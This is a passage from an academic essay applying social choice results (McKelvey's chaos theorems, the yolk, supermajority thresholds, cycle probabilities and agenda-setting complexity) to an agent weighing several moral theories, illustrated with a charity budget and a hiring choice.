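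McKelvey's (1979) *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* shows that these results don't depend on measuring preferences by distance. It assumes only that voters' preferences are continuous, roughly meaning that a tiny change in an option never makes a sudden difference to how good it is for them, and that no two voters' preferences coincide throughout any small region. Under these conditions, a majority path generally leads from almost any option to almost any other, including dominated ones. Cycles can stay within part of the space only if the preferences meet extremely restrictive conditions at the boundary of that part.

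The 1979 article also extends similar results from simple majority rule to any rule based on a strong simple game, in which one camp can win whenever the voters split into two. Voting by credence is such a game unless some group of theories has exactly half the credence. Unequal weights therefore don't avoid these results unless one theory has more than half the credence.

### Small steps and extra dimensions

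McKelvey's walk depends on jumps. Voters 1 and 2 would approve a gradual move from the centre of the triangle straight down to the line that joins them. At that line, the policy is as close to both voters as movement in that direction can bring it, so both would oppose going further. A proposal can get past the line with their support only by crossing it in a single step.

In 1978, Norman Schofield studied local cycles, which fit within an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of an option. He assumed that preferences are smooth, but not necessarily based on distance. If local cycles exist throughout a connected region, a continuous path can join any two options in it, with some majority supporting the movement at every moment. Miller warns that people often confuse this result with McKelvey's theorem.

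There are local cycles around the centre of the triangle. In one, the option moves in three equal steps of 0.01, first towards the line joining voters 1 and 2, then towards the line joining 1 and 3, then towards the line joining 2 and 3. Each step is at right angles to the line it approaches, and the two voters on that line approve it. Because the three directions are 120 degrees apart, the third step ends where the first began. The steps can be as small as we like, and the same majorities can move the option from any point inside the triangle to any other by taking more steps in some directions than in others.

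Short moves can't take the option far outside the triangle. Suppose it is just below the line joining voters 1 and 2. Seen from there, voter 3's ideal point lies between the other two, so any short move that pleases both voters 1 and 2 also pleases voter 3. Every majority for a short move therefore includes voter 3, so the option can only get closer to voter 3's ideal point. It was at most 1 from that point when it left the triangle, and the side it crossed is 0.866 from that point at its nearest, so it can never get more than about 0.13 beyond that side. On a plane, gradual change can cycle, but it cannot lead far into the dominated region as McKelvey's jumps can.

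A third dimension removes this limit. On a plane, an observer far from the ideal points sees them spread out from left to right, and the middle one determines the outcome of every short move. In three dimensions, the observer also sees them spread out up and down, like points on a plane, where there is usually no stable middle. Small sideways moves can therefore form cycles while each adds a slight drift outwards. Similarly, Feld and colleagues suspect that limiting the length of each step would eventually block outward movement in two dimensions but not in more.

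*Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (Schofield 1983) gives the number of dimensions at which each kind of instability begins. The results hold for almost all combinations of smooth preferences.

| Result | Odd number of voters | Even number of voters |
|---|---|---|
| No stable option | 2 or more dimensions | 3 or more |
| Cycles come arbitrarily close to every option | 3 or more | 4 or more |
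| Continuous majority paths form a single connected region | 4 or more | 5 or more |

The last threshold is three dimensions for an odd number of voters and four for an even number. One dimension below it, the space divides into finitely many regions, and continuous majority paths connect any two options in the same region.

Schofield (1984), in *Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets*, proves that under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto, local cycles cannot occur if the number of dimensions is at most the rule's Nakamura number minus two. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. For Jason's three theories it is three, because any two of them form a winning coalition and no theory belongs to all three pairs. Local cycles therefore cannot occur in one dimension, which agrees with Black's theorem.

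Some of the proofs about dimensions were wrong. McKelvey and Schofield (1986), in *Structural Instability of the Core*, had extended the analysis to rules that require a fixed number of votes, q out of n, for a change. Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that the existing proofs of when stable options almost never exist were incorrect, and worked out which dimensions the method supports. Saari then found the exact values. A voter's ideal point can be stable, and remain so after slight changes in preferences, only if the number of dimensions is at most 2q − n. For simple majority rule, this gives one dimension when n is odd and two when it is even, so the thresholds in the first row of the table still hold. McKelvey's 1976 theorem is unaffected because the reflection argument does not rely on the faulty proofs.

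Saari's formula also helps explain why extra dimensions cause instability. If a change needs 67 of 100 votes, 2q − n is 34, which is also the number of supporters a losing side with 33 votes would have to win over. Roughly, each new dimension is an issue on which a rival proposal can draw one more supporter from the winning side. A higher threshold for change therefore allows stability in more dimensions, though it does not guarantee stability for every set of preferences.

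### Paths that exist and paths that anyone takes

McKelvey proved that, when there is no stable option, a finite sequence of majority votes leads from almost any option to almost any other. The theorem does not imply that majority decisions will move all over the space, because infinitely many proposals would win at each point and the theorem contains no assumption about which of them somebody will make.

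The voters move outwards only because somebody keeps choosing proposals that make two of them slightly better off and the third much worse off. Every point in the triangle would unanimously beat the walk's last option, (1.5, 1.443), so almost any sensible proposal would undo the outward movement. A voter making proposals for her own benefit would also have no reason to propose an option outside the triangle, because the nearest point on the edge is better for her and everyone who would vote for the outside option would vote for that point too.

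The setter must also know everyone's preferences. As Feld and colleagues point out, the voters must vote sincerely on each pair and care about small differences even when they are almost indifferent between the options. A voter who ignored gains of 0.001 would end the 1% version of the walk at the first vote, but the setter could respond by stopping further short of the mirror image.

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, object to reading the theorems as a forecast that anything can happen. They argue that equilibrium and disequilibrium are properties of models, and that the same process may look chaotic in one model and orderly in another. For example, a committee's decisions might jump around with no apparent pattern, even though each one matches the ideal point of whoever is in the chair. The members' preferences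 alone would not explain the sequence, but an observer who also knew who would chair each decision could predict them all.

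## How much of this power carries over to moral theories

The chaos theorems concern voters who choose among points in a space. Nobody seems to have applied them to moral uncertainty in published work, so it is an inference that an agenda setter could lead a morally uncertain agent from almost any option to almost any other. The strength of the inference depends on how closely moral theories resemble those voters.

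The nearest precedent for a single agent is Field and Grofman (1990), *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, which is not about morality. It describes a person with several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, who prefers whichever of two options is closer to a majority of them. (The first author is the Scott Feld of the article on agenda control; the journal misspelled his name.) In the literature on moral uncertainty, Tarsney's *Normative uncertainty and social choice* (2019) proposes an uncovered-set decision rule named after McKelvey. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to decide which motions their moral parliament considers and how broad each one is, which leaves room for an agenda setter.

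Suppose Ruth has £90,000 a year to divide among poverty relief, farm animal welfare and pandemic prevention. If she spends it all, the amounts for any two causes determine the third, so her possible budgets form a triangle. Each corner represents a budget that goes entirely to one cause.

### Whether theories have ideal points

Many theories have an ideal point here, meaning that they rank one budget above all the others. If Ruth had billions to give, each cause would run short of good projects as she funded it, and a theory on which she should do the most good would rank one particular split highest. With £90,000 she will hardly affect the returns, so on the same theory she should put everything into the cause that does the most good per pound, and the ideal point is a corner of the triangle.

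A theory of this kind ranks budgets by adding up the good that each pound does, whereas McKelvey's 1976 theorem requires it to rank them by their distance from the corner. The 1979 theorem drops that requirement, but adding up can leave Ruth more exposed than ranking by distance would. Suppose she has three theories, each with less than half of her credence and each ranking budgets only by how much they give to its own cause, and that she may leave money unspent, which none of the theories values. The table shows three changes to an even split, in thousands of pounds.

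| Budget | Poverty | Animals | Pandemics | Unspent | Theories that favour the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First change | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | poverty, animals |
| Second change | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | poverty, pandemics |
| Third change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | animals, pandemics |

After three comparisons Ruth spends £3,000 and leaves £87,000 unspent, which all three theories rank below the even split. The loss is slower but does not stop if each theory also gives some value to the other causes. If each values a pound for either of the other causes half as much as a pound for its own, a similar sequence of three changes still leaves about £41,000 unspent.

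Ruth could refuse to consider any budget that leaves money unspent. If each theory values only one cause, no remaining budget is dominated, because more for one cause means less for another. But a setter who favours poverty relief can still direct nearly all the money to it, even if Ruth has only 30% credence in the theory that favours it. The setter proposes (0, 40, 50), then (1, 1, 88), then (88, 2, 0), where the figures are thousands for poverty relief, animals and pandemics, in that order. Two theories gain at each step.

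### Theories that leave options unranked

So far, all of Ruth's theories rank every budget. Tarsney argues in *Vive la Différence?* that moral theories differ in structure much more than the usual contrast between ordinal and cardinal theories suggests. Some allow infinite values, some have several dimensions of value, and some may only sort options into permissible and impermissible.

Pairwise majority can handle theories with extra structure because it uses only which of two options each theory ranks higher, regardless of whether the gap is small, large or infinite. Tarsney calls this way of dealing with diverse theories structural depletion, in which the agent ignores everything except some minimal structure that all theories share. It is difficult to say what that structure is. Tarsney considers one hypothesis that every moral theory must at least rank the options, and another that it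 need only identify which options are permissible, since that is enough to guide a choice.

If the second hypothesis is right, some theories have a whole region of acceptable budgets instead of an ideal point. Suppose Ruth has 60% credence in a theory on which she must give at least £20,000 to poverty relief and may do as she likes with the rest. This theory decides every comparison between a permissible and an impermissible budget. When both budgets are permissible, it supports neither, so the remaining 40% of her credence decides. If her three single-minded theories share that 40% about equally, the setter can still use the sequence in the table, except that its last step has to leave poverty relief with £20,000. Ruth would then spend £23,000 and waste £67,000, because the permissive theory protects only the £20,000 for poverty relief.

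Theories with incomparable values also rank neither option higher in many votes. Tarsney describes a structure with two dimensions of value in which one option ranks at least as high as another only if it does so on both. Most changes to Ruth's budget help one cause at the expense of another, so a theory that treats the causes as incomparable would rarely rank either side higher. Common-sense morality probably mixes several structures, and we can't draw a theory that does so as a point on a plane. Tarsney notes that common-sense morality allows precise comparisons when the same good could go to more or fewer people, but only rough ones between, say, the beauty of two things.

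### Prohibitions and absolute priorities

The 1979 theorem still assumes continuous rankings, and an absolute prohibition violates this assumption. If a theory forbids paying for experiments on live animals, then a budget with £1 for such experiments ranks below every budget without them. A theory with a lexical priority also violates the assumption, because it compares options by their most important value and considers the next only to break ties.

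McKelvey's proof no longer applies to an agent with theories like these, but she may still be open to the same manipulation. Suppose each of Ruth's theories gives its own cause absolute priority and uses the other causes only to break ties. All three changes in the table still go through, because each change gives more to the top-priority causes of both theories that support it.

A prohibition protects her when theories with more than half of her credence rank every forbidden option below every permitted one. No forbidden option can then beat a permitted one, so a setter who starts from a permitted option cannot lead her to a forbidden one in any number of steps. For example, a prohibition on waste would block the first change in the table if theories with most of her credence ranked every full budget above every partial one. If the theories that support a prohibition have less than half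 of her credence, the other theories can outvote them whenever they agree.

### Dimensions and the spread of credence

Ruth's budget has two dimensions when she divides it among three causes, and each further cause adds one. The theories may disagree along fewer dimensions. If they rank budgets by distance from their ideal points, and those points lie on one line, every median line passes through the median theory's ideal point. This could happen because the theories agree on how much to spend on pandemics and differ only over how to divide the rest. The median theory's ideal budget then beats every other budget, including those off the line.

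Politics offers some evidence of such simplification. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, cite findings that two dimensions explain more than 80% of the variation in votes in almost every United States Congress, although election platforms cover dozens of issues. They also prove that, as the number of issues grows, reducing them to a few randomly chosen ideological dimensions almost surely produces a stable option, even from the worst possible arrangement of voters. But their result requires the number of voters to grow too, so it offers little help to an agent with three or four theories. Moral disagreement may well reduce to a few questions, but even two, such as how much animals count and how much future people count, give enough dimensions for McKelvey's theorem.

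The spread of credence also matters. Two theories cannot produce a cycle, and the ideal point of a theory with 40% credence can remain unbeaten when the ideal points of three others with 20% each surround it. Ruth is in the worst position when she has three theories, each with less than half of her credence, whose ideal points form a triangle. If those theories rank budgets by distance from their ideal points, every budget loses to some other budget.

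### The yolk

McKelvey's theorem shows that a path exists but not how long it is. Feld and colleagues found limits on its length that depend on the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. The yolk's centre is a kind of middle of the ideal points, and its radius r measures how far the voters are from having a stable winner, with r equal to zero when there is one.

Their article assumes an odd number of voters with one vote each. To apply its arguments to an agent, we draw each median line so that no more than half of her credence lies on either side. The arguments need exactly one median line in each direction, and there is exactly one unless some group of theories has exactly half of her credence. The limits should therefore carry over to unequal credences.

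Suppose the current option is at distance d from the centre of the yolk. The furthest that a successful rival can get from it in any direction is just short of its mirror image across a median line. Now reflect the centre across the same line. The line passes within r of the centre, so the centre moves by at most 2r. Reflection preserves distances, which means that the option's mirror image is exactly as far from the centre as the option is from the centre's mirror image. This distance is at most d + 2r. One comparison can therefore take the agent at most 2r further out, and k comparisons can take her no further from the centre than

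d + 2kr.

In the triangle with sides of length 1 from the last section, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and its radius r is about 0.29. The bound allows a walk from the centre to reach distances of up to 0.58, 1.15 and 1.73 after one, two and three comparisons. The walk in that section reached 0.58, 1.00 and 1.53. The bound is exact for the first comparison and slightly too high afterwards. Feld and colleagues note that reaching a point just under 4r from the centre takes at least three comparisons in this triangle, although the bound would permit two. An option ten side-lengths from the centre would take at least 18 comparisons.

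A smaller yolk makes the setter's work much slower, so the setter's power grows only gradually as voters move away from positions that give a stable option. The last section described five voters, one at (0, 0) and four at equal distances around it, who lost their stable option when one of them moved by 0.1. Their yolk has a radius of only about 0.025. Each comparison takes the setter at most 0.05 farther from the centre, so reaching the distance of the outer voters takes about 20 comparisons.

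From any starting option, a setter can reach any option closer to the centre in at most two comparisons, whatever the size of the yolk. Feld and colleagues prove that if one option beats another and also beats everything the other beats, it must be closer to the centre. The starting option is further out than the target, so it can't beat both the target and everything the target beats. Either the target beats the starting option directly, or some third option beats the starting option and loses to the target. From more than 2r away, the setter can reach the centre in one comparison. An adviser who wants Ruth to settle on a middling budget therefore needs almost no control over the agenda, while one who wants an extreme budget needs a long list of proposals and an agent patient enough to go through it.

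Field and Grofman apply the same geometry to one person's choices. If one option is more than 2r closer to the centre than another, the person always prefers the closer one. Three options can form a cycle only if they are at similar distances from the centre. If the three form an equilateral triangle, for example, a cycle is possible only when the point equidistant from all three lies within 2r of the centre. Field and Grofman expect the circle to be small, so they conclude that such a person would be nearly consistent.

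The yolk is less likely to be small for an agent with few theories. Feld and colleagues expect it to shrink, or at least not to grow, as more voters join. With three theories at the corners of a triangle, the yolk takes up more than half the triangle's area. An agent who spreads her credence over dozens of views about how much weight to give animals, strangers and future people probably has a smaller yolk.

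These limits also assume that each theory ranks options by their distance from its ideal option. Feld and colleagues have a "strong intuition" that their results broadly extend to other preferences. That is plausible for theories that favour a definite split and count departures in every direction as about equally bad. It fails for Ruth's single-minded theories, where three comparisons were enough to waste nearly all her money.

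### Limiting the size of each change

A setter who moves an agent outwards has to make her jump back and forth across the space, and the jumps get longer as she goes. A rule against large changes therefore slows outward movement. As in the triangle, a reflection adds 4ab to the squared distance from the centre, where a is the option's distance from the median line and b is the centre's. The option travels 2a in the process, and b is never more than r. If no step may be longer than s, a single step from distance d can therefore take the agent no further from the centre than

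√(d² + 2rs).

Feld and colleagues give figures for a yolk with radius 1 and steps of at most 6. Without the limit on step length, one comparison could increase the distance by as much as 2.

| Distance from centre before | Greatest distance after one step | Gain as a share of the unrestricted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 4.58 | 79% |
| 5 | 6.08 | 54% |
| 7 | 7.81 | 41% |
| 10 | 10.58 | 29% |
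| 15 | 15.40 | 20% |
| 30 | 30.20 | 10% |

By the formula, going from distance 10 to distance 30 takes at least 67 steps, compared with at least 10 when steps can be any length.

A single agent can easily adopt such a rule, for instance by never moving more than a tenth of her budget at once. If theories rank budgets by distance, the rule makes it much harder to lead her to options that all of them reject. It gives her little protection inside a triangle of the theories' ideal points, where a setter can use short cycles to lead her from any point to any other. The rule also slows her down when she has good reason to make a large change, such as after learning that a charity she supports does harm.

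### Comparing the status quo last

If the status quo is voted on last, as in Anglo-American parliaments, the outcome has to be the status quo or an option that beats it. The outcome therefore lies at most d + 2r from the centre of the yolk, however long the agenda is, where d is the status quo's distance from that centre. Ruth could do the same by comparing whatever budget she arrives at with last year's before she sends any money.

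This takes one comparison and guarantees that she never ends up with a budget that all her theories rank below last year's. If last year's budget was the even split, all her theories would rank it above the final budget in the first table. The setter could instead stop after the first change, since (31, 31, 0) beats the even split, and Ruth would waste £28,000 instead of £87,000. So the outcome can still be a dominated option, as long as the status quo doesn't dominate it.

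The protection also depends on keeping the same status quo. If Ruth reviews her budget every year and treats last year's as the default each time, the setter gets one successful change a year, and after k years the limit is d + 2kr again. She would do better to keep a fixed reference point, such as the budget she chose before the adviser arrived, though it becomes less relevant as circumstances change. Somebody also has to choose the status quo, which could be last year's budget, an even split or giving nothing. If the adviser makes that choice, he regains some of the agenda setter's power.

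Voters may also be able to defend themselves by looking ahead. When they do so and know a fixed agenda, Feld and colleagues put the limit at d + 4r. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in the settings it covers, a setter who can adapt each proposal to the last result gets her favourite outcome even when voters look ahead.

### Requiring a minimum gain

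The walk out of the triangle relied on theories that support a switch for a tiny gain. Suppose instead that a theory supports a switch only if the new option is closer to its ideal point by at least m. The setter then has to stop at least m short of the mirror image, and a step of length t adds at most (2r − m)t to the squared distance from the centre, instead of 2rt. If m is greater than 2r, every switch brings the agent closer to the centre, so she can't cycle.

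In the triangle, 2r is 0.58. A margin that large would stop Ruth from moving at all once she was inside, because no switch from a point in the triangle brings two theories closer by more than 0.5 each. If she starts at the centre, a margin of 0.08 is enough to keep her there, because no rival brings two theories closer by more than 0.077 each. But with that smaller margin, a setter could still take her from a default at (0.5, −0.289), 0.58 from the centre, to a point 0.85 from the centre.

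A margin can also keep the agent at a worse budget when every theory slightly prefers another, because none of the gains is large enough. She can safely make an exception for unanimous improvements. The centre of the yolk lies among the ideal points, so any switch to a budget closer to every theory's ideal point also moves her closer to the centre.

A more basic problem is that an ordinal theory doesn't measure how large a gain is. Ruth could use the distance between budgets as a stand-in, but that measures how different two budgets are, not necessarily how much better one is. Tarsney similarly objects that an agent who gives an ordinal theory numerical scores adds information that the theory doesn't contain.

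### Requiring a supermajority

Ruth can avoid measuring gains by requiring more credence for a switch. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no rival can beat the mean voter's favourite option under a 64% majority rule. Crès and Ünver explain that in an earlier version of the result, the voters' ideal points come from a suitably concave distribution over a bounded region without holes or dents. A 64% majority suffices in any number of dimensions.

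The result might help an agent whose uncertainty is a matter of degree. Suppose Ruth is confident of the general form of morality and unsure only how much weight to give animals and future people. Each pair of weights may imply a different ideal budget, and her credence falls gradually as the weights become less plausible. If the distribution of her credence meets the conditions, she can choose the average of these ideal budgets, weighted by credence, and theories with 64% of her credence will never all prefer the same alternative to it.

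When credence is split among three separate theories, the conditions fail. If each theory has a third, any two of them have 66.7%, so a 64% rule blocks no change that two of them support. Crès and Ünver report Greenberg's earlier result that, in n dimensions, a threshold of n/(n + 1) guarantees a stable option however voters are spread, provided that preferences are continuous and convex. This threshold is two-thirds on a plane and three-quarters in three dimensions, and it approaches unanimity as the number of dimensions grows. The triangle with equal voters is the worst case on a plane. For three equal theories, any threshold above two-thirds requires unanimity, which makes every option inside the triangle stable.

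The argument is simpler for a short list of options. In a cycle of three options, a theory with a consistent ranking can support at most two of the three steps, so average support for the steps can't exceed two-thirds. A threshold above two-thirds therefore rules out every cycle of three. To rule out cycles of four, the threshold has to exceed three-quarters.

A lower threshold can prevent cycles when credences are unequal. If three theories have credences of 49%, 49% and 2%, a 64% rule allows a switch only when both of the larger theories rank the new option higher, so no cycle can arise. If the agent starts at the centre of the triangle, the setter can still move her slightly past the line between those two theories' ideal points, but never further than 0.58 from either point.

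The order can still affect whom Jason hires. Suppose he keeps the current applicant unless at least 64% of his credence favours the next one. A still replaces B and C still replaces A, each with 70%, but B, with only 60%, no longer replaces C. C is now the only applicant whom nobody can replace, which fits the intuition of MacAskill and colleagues that C should get the job. Five of the six possible orders lead to C. In the order B, C, A, however, C fails to replace B, A then replaces B, and Jason hires A without comparing A with C.

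A supermajority rule also needs a status quo that deserves its advantage. People make plans around existing laws, so a parliament has some reason to favour those laws. Ruth's current budget may be only a habit, yet under a 64% rule she would keep it even if she were 60% confident that a particular alternative was better. Jason has no status quo, so the first applicant he considers takes its place. If he requires more than 70%, nobody can replace that applicant, so the setter can choose the winner by putting that person first.

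## Evidence on cycles and agenda influence

Under the elimination procedure, the order of comparisons matters only when no option is a Condorcet winner. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens with moral theories weighted by credence. The evidence comes from probability models, elections and committees, so its relevance depends on how closely a person's theories resemble the voters in each.

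### Cycles among random rankings

The usual starting point is the impartial culture model from social choice theory, in which each voter independently picks a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. With three voters and three options, each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 216 combinations. The majorities cycle only if the three rankings are rotations of one another, as Jason's are. There are two sets of rotations, one for each direction of the cycle, and the voters can divide the three rankings in each set among themselves in six ways. So 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a cycle.

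The same figure applies to three theories with unequal credences, as long as each has less than half, because any two still outvote the third. If the agent's credences are drawn at random from the triangle of possible credences, the chance of a cycle falls to 1.4%, because cycles are possible in only a quarter of that triangle.

With very many voters, the chance rises to about 8.8%. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) gives a formula for the limit with any number of options. For three options, the chance that a particular one beats both of the others works out as

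1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 30.4%.

The first term would be the option's chance of winning both contests if they were independent. The second term is needed because voters who rank the option first support it in both. Each of the three options has the same chance of winning both, so there is a Condorcet winner 91.2% of the time.

Longer lists make cycles much more likely. In simulations with 25 voters and random rankings, the chance that no option beats all the others rises from 8.4% with three options to 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. An agent may have far fewer theories than that and far more options. Robert May and Lisa Sauermann worked out what happens in such cases, as *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) recounts. With a fixed odd number of voters, 2k − 1, and a growing number of options n, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to

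n^(−(k − 1)/k).

With three voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as the number of options raised to the power −1/2, so quadrupling the options roughly halves the chance. With five voters the exponent is −2/3, so multiplying the options by eight cuts the chance to about a quarter. If moral theories ranked options at random, an agent with a few theories and a very long list of options would almost never have a Condorcet winner.

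### Why moral theories may differ in either direction

Moral theories agree more often than random rankings would, which makes cycles rarer. Nearly all of them rank saving a life above letting someone die for no reason, and many differ only in detail. If two of an agent's three theories always rank the options alike, and each theory has less than half of her credence, the ranking those two share decides every comparison and no cycle can arise.

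But correlation can also make cycles more common. Suppose each of three theories has one of the three rotated rankings, all equally likely. The majorities then cycle in 6 of 27 combinations, or 22%. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann 2022) rejects the suggestion that random rankings are the worst case, and finds the smallest possible chance of a Condorcet winner for any number of options and any odd number of voters.

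With enough voters, a cycle becomes almost certain even if the three rotated rankings are only slightly more likely than the other three. If each rotated ranking has an 18% chance and each of the others has about 15.3%, every majority in the cycle has an expected share of 51.3%.

An agent is also more likely to resort to a voting rule when her theories disagree. Suppose she does so only when each of her three theories favours a different option. Of the 216 random combinations, 48 fit this description, including all 12 that produce cycles. The chance of a cycle is therefore 25% in these cases, compared with 5.6% across all combinations.

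More realistic models of voters usually produce fewer cases without a Condorcet winner than impartial culture does, at least when there are few options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports simulations by Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig with 15 voters whose preferences follow a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options, but in only 59% with 50.

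Small groups seem to produce more cycles in practice too. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of its nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. The small polls are probably the better guide here because few people spread their credence over hundreds of theories, though voters' opinions may be correlated with one another quite differently than moral theories are.

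### The dispute between Riker and Mackie

Political scientists have argued about how often cycles occur because of what it might imply for democracy. William Riker claimed in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that the results of voting are arbitrary and meaningless. Mackie (2009) summarises the argument in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*. Cycles can make an outcome depend on the path and on whoever controls the agenda. Voters can misreport their preferences, and different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. An observer who sees only the result therefore can't tell what the voters wanted.

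One of Riker's examples was a series of votes in the United States House of Representatives in 1846 on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in land acquired from Mexico. Riker reconstructed the members' preferences and concluded that the majorities formed a cycle.

Mackie replies that cycles are absent or trivial among mass electorates and that nobody has demonstrated them in real legislatures. On this view, path dependence and agenda control matter little, and equal access to the agenda could remedy what remains of them. Mackie also relies on the uncovered set. An option belongs to this set if no rival beats both it and everything it beats. If voters' ideal points cluster around the middle of a plane, the uncovered set shrinks towards the centre as the number of voters rises above about nine. In laboratory experiments that rewarded committee members according to how close the outcome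 came to an assigned ideal point, Bianco and colleagues found that the uncovered set predicted 93% of the outcomes.

In *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, Ingham (2013) thinks that Mackie greatly overstates the case, partly because the word "cycle" is ambiguous. A static cycle is a pattern in the voters' preferences, while a dynamic cycle is a process in which a group adopts one policy after another and eventually returns to the first. Mackie took stable outcomes in the laboratory as evidence against the chaos theorems. But the experimenters had deliberately chosen preferences with no Condorcet winner, so there were static cycles even when the committee settled on an option.

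Agenda control requires only a static cycle. Jason hires C and never reconsiders, but whoever arranged his comparisons may have decided that C would get the job. So we could not conclude from a record of stable decisions that nobody steered them.

Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of cycles in their surveys of real electorates. Ingham also notes that these surveys concern finite lists of options, and don't cover choices such as dividing a budget among three categories, where results like Plott's suggest that a Condorcet winner will rarely exist. Ingham concludes that there is no conclusive evidence that cycles are rare, and that there is good theoretical reason to expect them when people allocate money or choose combinations of tax rates.

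Mackie concedes part of this. In a pure contest over shares, the uncovered set is about as large as the whole collection of ideal points, although some legislatures settle such contests by giving everyone a share. Mackie also claims that impartial culture maximises the chance of cycles, but Sauermann's result shows that this is not true in general. It seems fair to accept that cycles are rare when thousands of people choose among three or four candidates, but this offers little reassurance in Ruth's case, because she has three theories and a budget to divide.

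Discussion might help groups more than Ingham allows, but the evidence is thin. Agreement about which dimensions matter doesn't prevent cycles unless people agree that only one matters. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that deliberation brought preferences closer to a single dimension. However, the participants already had a Condorcet winner before deliberating, so the experiment couldn't show that deliberation removes cycles.

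### Attempts to steer a group

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, describe an attempt at agenda control outside the laboratory. Both belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which kinds. Preliminary discussions had narrowed the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda and designed it to lead to the fleet they wanted, which the club then chose.

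Levine and Plott also ran several series of experiments with groups of students. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They didn't know how wide that range was. The club is a single case, and the people reporting it were trying to get their way. A 1977 article in the *Virginia Law Review* gives more details of the club's case, but it and the 1978 article both grew out of a working paper by Levine and Plott (1975), so neither independently confirms the other.

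A few hundred fleets are too many to compare pair by pair in one meeting, so the agenda has to divide them into groups, perhaps by first asking how many aircraft the club should own. This gives the setter an extra source of influence, because members have to judge a whole group of options at once. One member might judge a group by the best fleet it contains and another by the worst. Ruth would face the same problem if an adviser first asked whether she wanted to spend more on people or on animals, and only later which projects she would fund.

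In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) criticise earlier theory for considering only amendment agendas, the type on which the elimination procedure is modelled. They show that agendas have more influence when all the types common in parliamentary practice are available, even if voters act strategically.

People who control an agenda seem to use it for their own benefit. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favoured early proposals, and chairs who controlled the sequence arranged it to their own advantage. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did. The experiment provides little evidence about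 cycles, and an agent's theories can trade votes only if her decision rule allows it. But it suggests that a group may tolerate a self-interested agenda setter even when everyone can see the order.

### Finding an order that works

Somebody who wants to control an agenda also has to find the right one. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, asked how hard this is for a computer when every voter's complete ranking is known. For the elimination procedure, the number of steps grows no faster than

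n × m² + m³,

where n is the number of voters and m the number of options. For ten theories and twenty options this comes to 12,000, which is trivial.

The setter's task is even easier under the successive procedure. The setter puts the intended winner last and builds the list backwards, each time adding to the front any option that a majority would not rank above everything already on the list. If options remain but none qualifies, the intended winner can't win in any order.

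In Julia's case, a setter who wants an innocent verdict puts the retrial first, the guilty verdict second and the innocent verdict last, which is the order that led her to reject the retrial. No order can produce a guilty verdict, because guilty loses to both alternatives.

Gaps in the rankings make the task harder. Bredereck and colleagues prove that, under either procedure, it is NP-complete to decide whether an option could win for some way of filling the gaps, so no known fast method solves every case. A cautious setter would rather know whether an option wins however the gaps are filled. That is easy to check for the successive procedure but hard in general for the elimination procedure.

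When votes have unequal weights, the first of these questions is hard even with three options. Suppose an agent considers A, then B, then P, and the setter wants P. Nearly all the agent's theories rank A above P, but the setter doesn't know where they rank B. A theory can help block A by ranking B first, but it then also supports B against P. P can therefore win only if the theories that rank B first have almost exactly half of the agent's credence. Finding out whether any group of theories has the right total credence is hard when there are many theories and their credences have many digits.

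The difficulty of the computation is unlikely to protect a real person from an agenda setter. A dozen theories form only 4,096 groups, and a computer can check them all quickly. The setter may still fail for lack of information.

Bredereck and colleagues also tested how often agenda control was possible in real data. They took 135 sets of complete rankings from Preflib, a library of preference data, and counted how many options other than the original winner could win under some order. The table gives the averages.

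| Procedure | Three or four options | Five or more options |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | 0% | 3.5% |
| Successive | 15.7% | 8.1% |

The zero means that all 108 sets with three or four options had a Condorcet winner. If the rankings had been random, about a dozen sets would have had no Condorcet winner. The successive procedure was easier to control because, as in Julia's case, the order of the options can change its outcome even when there is a Condorcet winner.

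These figures are good evidence that agenda control is rarely possible when many people rank a short, fixed list. They are weaker evidence about an agent with three sharply different theories, and they don't cover cases where the setter can add options to the list.

### What the setter has to know

An agenda setter doesn't need to know an agent's exact credences, only which groups of theories have more than half of the total. If no group has exactly half, three theories allow only four patterns, because either one of them has a majority alone or any two outvote the third. Four theories allow 12 patterns and five allow 81. With so few patterns to tell apart, a setter may need only a rough idea of the agent's moral outlook.

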